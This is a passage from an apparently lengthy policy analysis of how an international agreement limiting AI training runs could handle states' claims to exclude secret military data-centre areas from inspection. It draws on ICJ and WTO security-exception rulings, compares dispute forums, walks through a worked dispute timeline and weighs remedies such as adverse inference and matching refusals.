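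One experimental alternative for military computing is a small data centre inside a shipping container. Both states would first inspect the hardware. The owner would then seal the container and move it to a secret location, while monitoring equipment continued to show that nobody had tampered with it. If the equipment stopped signalling for too long, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection. Two states could agree that their armed forces would use such containers only to run models in secret, and that all major training would take place in large data centres at known locations.

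Containers have practical problems. A rival might find one by causing an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting when the container's sensors reacted. Broken chips would have to wait for another joint inspection or go unrepaired. Harack and colleagues themselves call the idea highly speculative.

The paper predicts that companies will adjust their products and supply chains to escape rules, as Nvidia did when it designed new chips for China after the United States restricted its exports. A company could use a defence contract for the same purpose, but the paper's discussion of this behaviour does not mention such contracts. Its passage on exemptions refers to requests by states and does not address whether a private company's site could qualify.

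Baker and colleagues try to make exclusions less necessary. Their confidential checks could apply at any large site, and the rules they hope to verify include limits on military AI. The summary of their paper does not propose separate treatment for military sites or defence contractors, which might matter little if the technology worked. Until it does, these four proposals give negotiators the least guidance on sites such as a contractor's mixed facility.

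### Would major powers accept the tests?

A major power may refuse any test that it does not control. The United States, for example, kept sole discretion over what to exclude from nuclear inspections, and Congress gave the President power to refuse chemical weapons inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states would join an AI agreement only if it suited their security and economic interests. They also warn that applying different checks to different sites could seem unfair and make an agreement less viable.

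The best argument against a broad exclusion is that it also protects rivals. Suppose the United States and China each have 100 large data centres, five of which contain secret enclaves. If each government can exclude whatever it likes, either can close all 100 to inspectors. Under the combined rule, each could close only the enclaves at five sites. The United States would give up the power to close 95 sites that contain no military secrets. In return, it could inspect 95 such sites in China and the commercial parts of the other five.

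Rivals have accepted equal restrictions before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors outside each other's designated factories could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. According to Scher and colleagues, the inspectors could not enter the factories. Both governments kept their production secrets, and neither could exempt a suspicious lorry from inspection on its own. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it.

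The reply will not persuade every government. A state may prefer an agreement under which neither side can see much if it wants to break the agreement, or if it values its lead more than information about its rival. The exchange may also be unequal, because a country with many more data centres would open more buildings and a country with a secretive government might reveal more at each one.

Under the combined rule, a government would still choose which areas to declare, apply its own secrecy rules and select the official who signs. But it would no longer be the only judge of whether it had met the conditions. Many of those conditions concern dates, walls, cables and power lines, which inspectors can check without deciding whether a military secret is important.

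If that was still too much, negotiators could give each state a small quota of computing power to exclude without giving reasons or passing the other tests. With a limit of 10^26 operations, even several thousand chips might be tolerable. Each government would have complete control over a few sites, and inspectors would keep access to the rest. This compromise would be much harder to reach under the 2025 draft's limit of 10^24, because a quota of 79 chips would be of little use to a major military.

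## Settling disputes over a claimed exclusion

A list of conditions for excluding a site achieves little if the state that wants the exclusion also decides whether it has met them. Suppose the United States says a whole campus qualifies, and China says most of it is an ordinary commercial data centre. Somebody would have to decide who was right, preferably before the suspected training run finished. No international court appears to have ruled on whether a state may keep arms inspectors out of a secret facility, but judges have reviewed security claims in disputes over mined ports, a criminal file and steel tariffs.

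### Whether anyone may review a security claim

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, over the mining of its ports and American support for the Contra rebels. Part of its case relied on a 1956 friendship treaty, which let either country take measures "necessary to protect" its essential security interests. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the court held that it could decide for itself what was necessary, because the treaty did not say "which it considers necessary", as a well-known trade agreement did. It found that neither the mining nor a later trade embargo met the test. The United States, which had already stopped taking part in the case, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

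*Djibouti v. France* (2008) concerned a clause that did include the word "considers". Djibouti wanted the French file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge whose body was found there in 1995. The two countries had promised to help each other's criminal investigations, but either could refuse if it considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. The ICJ accepted that this gave France wide discretion, but said the court could still check whether France had acted in good faith.

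That check was light. The ICJ found it sufficient that the French judge in charge of the file had written that the file contained declassified military secrets and witness statements from another case. *Declaration of Judge Keith*, by a member of the court, cites this passage to show how limited the court understood its power to be.

France still lost on one point. The treaty required a state to give reasons for refusing, and the ICJ's *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008) records that France had not given Djibouti any. International Law Observer quotes the court's view that a brief explanation was more than a courtesy, since it lets a state "substantiate its good faith" and may help the other side change its request. The court's finding was the only remedy, and France did not have to hand over the file. Under a similar clause in an AI agreement,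 a government would have to explain why it refused an inspection, but the inspectors might never get in.

The Nicaragua judges had in mind the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which is now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Russia relied on this clause to defend its restrictions on transporting Ukrainian goods through its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that a WTO panel could only record that Russia had used the exception.

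*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the panel's 2019 ruling, which rejected Russia's argument about review and then decided the case in Russia's favour. The panel broke the clause into separate questions, which the table applies to a data centre.

| Question in the Russia case | Who decides | Similar question about a data centre |
|---|---|---|
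| Was there an emergency? | The panel | Is there classified work in the area? |
| Did Russia act during it? | The panel | Did the state declare the area in time? |
| Which essential security interests were at stake? | The state, in good faith and with some explanation | What kind of secret needs protection? |
| Could the measures plausibly protect them? | The panel, which rejects only implausible claims | Could a visit plausibly expose the secret? |
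| Were the measures necessary? | The state | Must the state refuse the visit, or would managed access be enough? |

The rule in the last row would cause trouble in an AI agreement, because a government that alone decided whether managed access was enough could close a site to inspectors whenever it had any plausible secret there. Negotiators who wanted reviewers to decide this would have to say so in the text.

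The panel expected a state to explain more the further its situation was from war. Russia described its emergency partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, saying it could not disclose more. The panel accepted Russia's account of its interests as "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had already recognised an armed conflict. A government that wanted to close a commercial campus to inspectors in peacetime would have to explain its interests much more fully.

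The panel also gave a "glaring example" of bad faith, in which a state relabels ordinary trade interests as essential security interests to escape its obligations. A state does the same when it designates commercial training as strategic. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) reviews the ruling and concludes that it gives later panels a way to examine possible abuses.

Two other parts of Article XXI bear more directly on AI. The first covers trade in goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", which a developer with a Pentagon contract might cite. The panel said that a measure must have a close and genuine relationship to such trade, and a training run for the general market would probably fail that test even if the armed forces later bought the model. The second lets a state withhold, in any situation, information whose disclosure it considers contrary to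 its essential security interests. Inspectors mostly want information, so a government could refuse far more under this paragraph than under the one Russia used, and anyone drafting an AI agreement should avoid copying this paragraph.

### The American objection to review

The United States told the Russia panel that a state's security claim was "non-justiciable", meaning that the panel had no legal standard by which to judge it. The panel rejected this argument too. China accepted that the panel could review Russia's claim, though it urged extreme caution, and it might still refuse to let outsiders judge its own military secrets.

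In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the United States over duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, which the first Trump administration had imposed in the name of national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had brought the complaints. In the report on China's complaint (WTO, 2022), the panel did not find that the United States had acted during a war or other emergency in international relations. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) notes that American lawyers did not argue that such an emergency existed until their closing statements, while still insisting that nobody could review the claim.

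On the day of the rulings, the US Trade Representative's office said it did not intend to remove the duties as a result (USTR, 2022). In January 2023 the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because Washington had blocked their appointment. Kobayashi (2024), in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, explains that the WTO has therefore never adopted the report on China's complaint. The seats remain vacant, and on 24 November 2026, when 132 members proposed filling them for the 102nd time, the United States opposed the proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

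In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the United States asks WTO members to adopt its view of Article XXI, the security exception, as an official interpretation. A panel would then only "note the invocation" of the exception, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). A General Council meeting in October ended without decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. If an AI agreement contained the same rule, reviewers could only record that a government had closed a data centre to inspection.

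The United States once held this view less firmly. When governments drafted Article XXI in 1947, the American delegate warned that an exception for any measure relating to a country's security "would permit anything under the sun". He wanted to stop countries from using security as cover for commercial measures. The panel in the Russia case relied on this history.

One American criticism of the steel rulings is fair. USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2023) objects that the panels would let a state act only after relations had nearly broken down, when much of the damage might already have happened. Armed forces keep secrets in peacetime too, so an AI agreement that protected those secrets only during an emergency would be useless to them. Protection should instead depend on whether a particular area actually contains classified work, as it does under the tests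 described earlier.

The American government also argues that review is futile because no state would give up a measure it thought essential to its security. Its own conduct supports that prediction, since it complied with neither the Nicaragua judgment nor the steel rulings. But those decisions came years after the United States had acted, and they required it to reverse policies it had defended in public. A quick ruling that required it to open the commercial halls but let it keep the secret room closed would demand less, though it is uncertain whether the United States would comply even then.

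### Four forums for a dispute

Negotiators could choose a council of governments, a commission of the two states, a panel of experts or a court. The times in the table are rough estimates from past cases, except the time for the expert panel, which has no close precedent.

| Forum | Who sees secret evidence | Who can block a result | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political council | Member governments, if the host shares it | Any state with a veto, or enough allies to defeat a vote | Hours to weeks |
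| Bilateral commission | The other state's officials, if the host shares it | Either state | Months or years |
| Standing panel of cleared experts | The experts, at a place the host controls | Nobody, though the host can withhold evidence | Days, if the agreement sets deadlines |
| Court | The judges and normally the other state, if the host submits it | Either state, by refusing jurisdiction in advance | Two to four years |

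A council of governments can decide quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council has only 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, and the IAEA's Board took about seven weeks to reject North Korea's claim about its waste sites. But governments vote with their allies in mind, and few armed forces would show secret files to dozens of foreign delegations. Scher and colleagues would keep their council small so that it could respond quickly to new developments, but the United States and China, the states most likely to be in the dispute, would each have a veto.

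A bilateral commission protects secrets because it meets in private and neither side has to show the other anything, but it has no way to end a disagreement. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The two countries' Standing Consultative Commission could not settle the dispute, and the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

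A state can also refuse to meet. In August 2022 Russia temporarily exempted all its sites from inspection under New START, the last US-Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons. The treaty allowed exemptions in exceptional circumstances, and Russia complained that travel restrictions gave American inspectors an unfair advantage. The treaty's commission was due to meet in Cairo that November, but Russia postponed the meeting and then suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. A commission would still be useful for agreeing on routine matters, such as which meters inspectors may bring.

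A court would be more independent than either. However, neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so an AI agreement would have to give the court authority over these disputes. A court also normally lets each side answer the other's evidence, which is awkward if the evidence is secret. According to the WTO report, the panel in the Russia case adopted special rules for confidential business information. But when Russia complained that the European Union had published its own arguments in the case, the panel replied that legal arguments are not inherently secret. A government could similarly publish its legal case for closing a data centre to inspectors and keep the supporting files private.

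A standing panel of security-cleared experts seems best placed to decide whether an area qualifies for exclusion. Daley suggests a cleared or jointly trusted panel for a related task, testing whether verification methods work. The panel would keep the details confidential and publish its conclusions with an estimate of their uncertainty. He warns that such a panel is useless unless both governments trust it with their information.

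The United States and China could agree in advance on a list of, say, 15 experts from other countries, each of whom either government could reject before the list became final. Three of them, drawn by lot, would hear each dispute. An ordinary security clearance would not lead both governments to trust an expert, because it means only that one government has approved that person. Drawing up the list beforehand would also avoid the delay in the WTO's Russia case, where 77 days passed between the decision to set up a panel and the appointment of its members, whom the Director-General had to choose.

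The three experts would read secret files in a room that the host controlled and would take nothing away. They would answer only the questions in the agreement, such as whether classified work occupied the whole area. The host could still mislead them by forging files or withholding important ones. The experts could compare the files with power readings and the physical boundary, but a government that had prepared its deception carefully might fool them.

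### How long the courts took

The WTO set up the Russia panel on 21 March 2017, and the panel gave its final report to the two governments on 28 March 2019. A developer that needed 90 days for each training run could have completed eight runs in that time. According to the ICJ (1986), Nicaragua filed its case on 9 April 1984, and the developer could also have completed eight runs before the judgment. The ICJ summary records that Djibouti filed its case on 9 January 2006, and its wait for judgment was long enough for nine runs. The steel case lasted from January 2019 to December 2022, long enough for about fifteen runs.

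Such delay matters more for AI than for tariffs. A government that loses a dispute can remove the tariff, even if it does not repay what importers have lost. But a company that has finished a forbidden model can copy the weights in minutes, and nobody can later be sure that every copy is gone. Daley writes that detection after a model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". A late ruling also makes cheating more attractive, as in the simple model described earlier.

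Courts can order temporary measures before they reach judgment. The ICJ did so in the Nicaragua case 31 days after the application. But the 97,000 commercial chips on the example campus would need only about 30 days to perform 10^26 operations, so an order issued that quickly would still come too late to interrupt a run that began on the day of the application.

### One dispute, day by day

Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs above 10^26 operations and refers disputes to an expert panel. The United States has declared a company's whole campus of 100,000 chips secret, although only 3,000 of them are in a classified enclave. Grid readings show the campus has drawn a steady 150 megawatts for 20 days. That fits a large training run, but the company might also have been unusually busy serving customers.

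| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | China requests an inspection, names the rule it thinks the company has broken and submits the power readings. The United States claims its exclusion. |
| 1 | Monitors seal the loading doors and connect their own meter to the campus's power supply. The company preserves its computing records and gives the panel a code computed from them, so that later changes will show. |
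| 2 | The United States delivers a written justification, with a secret annex for the panel. |
| 3 | The panel decides whether the request is serious. If it is, the company must switch off half its commercial chips. |
| 4 to 9 | The panel reads the annex, walks round the enclave's boundary and questions officials. |
| 10 | The panel rules. |
| 11 to 14 | Inspectors enter the areas that do not qualify. If the United States refuses, the consequences begin. |

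The written justification should contain a map of the area, the dates on which officials approved the rooms and networks, the reasons managed access would not be enough, and an offer of other evidence. It need not describe the secret work. The United States could later add supporting detail, but not an entirely new reason like the one it relied on near the end of the steel case. Without that rule, a government could wait to learn what the panel doubted and then invent an answer.

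On these facts, the United States would lose most of its claim. The approvals would cover one room, and the panel would find uncleared researchers and an internet connection in the commercial halls. The ruling would therefore exempt the enclave from inspection but allow inspectors to examine the other 97,000 chips under managed access.

The sealed doors would stop anyone from removing chips or storage drives unnoticed, but they would not stop the training. The power reduction is meant to stop it, or at least slow it down. At full speed, the 97,000 chips perform about 3.35 × 10^24 operations a day. At that rate, a run that had already lasted 20 days would reach the limit on day 9 of the dispute, before the panel ruled. With half the chips off from day 3, it would reach about 9.6 × 10^25 operations by the end of day 14, just under the limit. The monitors could check compliance at the meter,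 where the campus's demand should fall to about 77 megawatts.

If China had noticed the run later, after 25 days at full speed, cutting it to half power would not be enough, because it would still pass the limit on day 6 of the dispute. The panel would then need the authority to order a complete stop. The company might also send a saved copy of the partly trained model to another campus and continue there, so the order would have to cover the run wherever it moved, and monitors would have to watch the company's other large sites.

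A false alarm that left 48,500 chips idle for 11 days would cost the company about $26 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the panel should look at the evidence before ordering the reduction. If the panel found that China had made the accusation in bad faith, China should pay. If the accusation was honest but wrong, the two governments could share the cost through a common fund.

If a dispute were too complicated to settle in ten days, the host could ask for another week, provided the company switched off all its commercial chips in the meantime. The shutdown would cost about $4.7 million a day, so a government with a good case would have a reason to ask only for the time it needed, and one hiding a training run would gain nothing by stalling.

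### Consequences that need no enforcement

No police force could make the United States or China open a data centre. The other side would have to rely on measures it could take itself, or that took effect automatically under the agreement. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be, such as tougher inspections and the suspension of access to each other's markets.

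If a state withholds evidence without a good reason, others may draw an **adverse inference**, which is an assumption that the evidence would have counted against that state. International judges have been cautious about doing this. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the United Kingdom refused to give the ICJ certain naval orders because they were secret, and the court did not hold the refusal against it. But the court also said that when one state controls the place where an incident happened, the injured state may rely more freely on indirect evidence. Inspectors shut out of a data centre are in much the same position as the injured state.

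An AI agreement could specify exactly what the other parties may infer from a refusal. If the United States ignored the ruling, they could assume that all 97,000 commercial chips had been used for a single training run since the last reliable readings. After about 30 days, they could treat the limit as broken. The United States could stop the count at any time by letting the inspectors in. This would be fairer than treating every refusal as proof of guilt, a mistake that Iraq's obstruction of inspectors encouraged.

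A rival might still request visits to one secret site after another, both to learn what it can and to make the refusals look suspicious. The inference should therefore apply only after the panel has rejected a claim, and each government should have a limited number of requests a year. If a powerful state ignores the ruling, an inference doesn't need that state's cooperation, but it may do no more than embarrass the state unless the other parties are willing to act on what they have assumed.

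**Loss of future exclusions** would punish a state that made a false claim. The state could lose the right to exclude that site for perhaps three years, or have a smaller allowance of secret computing elsewhere. This would matter most to a government with many real secrets, because one dishonest claim would put them at risk. It would be too harsh for an honest mistake, such as including one room too many in the excluded area, so the panel should have to find bad faith before imposing it.

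A hostile government might try to strip a rival of protection with weak accusations, but it would have to persuade the panel each time. The larger problem is that a powerful state could keep the site closed anyway. The penalty would still remove its legal excuse, and other states could treat each further refusal as a breach without another review. But if the penalty exposed a real military programme, the state might prefer to leave the agreement, and inspectors would then lose access to its other sites.

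Matching refusals would hurt more. If the United States wrongly closed 97,000 commercial chips to inspection, China could close up to the same amount of computing power until inspectors entered the American campus. The United States supported a similar principle at the WTO under the Biden administration, which argued that a member harmed by another's security measure should seek "rebalancing" through a non-violation claim. In such a claim, the member says it has lost a benefit it was entitled to expect, without asking anyone to judge whether the measure was justified. It may receive compensation, but the other state need not withdraw the measure. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog asked in March 2026 whether the Trump administration still agreed.

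Rebalancing suits a government that will not let outsiders judge its secrets, but it works less well for inspections than for trade. Countries that raise tariffs against each other both lose sales, which gives them a reason to stop. But if both wanted to train forbidden models, they might be content to close their data centres to each other. A state with something to hide could even request an inspection it expected its rival to refuse, then use the refusal as an excuse to close its own sites.

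After Russia suspended its participation in New START, the United States responded in kind by stopping most of the notifications the treaty required and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. American officials hoped this would bring Russia back into compliance. It did not, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without inspections having resumed.

An AI agreement could reduce that danger by allowing a matching refusal only after the panel had ruled, limiting it to the same amount of computing power and ending it as soon as inspectors gained access. The parties should also keep the power meters and remote monitoring running at every site during the dispute. Matching refusals would work best between two states that had similar numbers of data centres and badly wanted to inspect each other's. A small country with one modest data centre would have little to close to inspectors, so it would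 depend on larger partners to respond for it.
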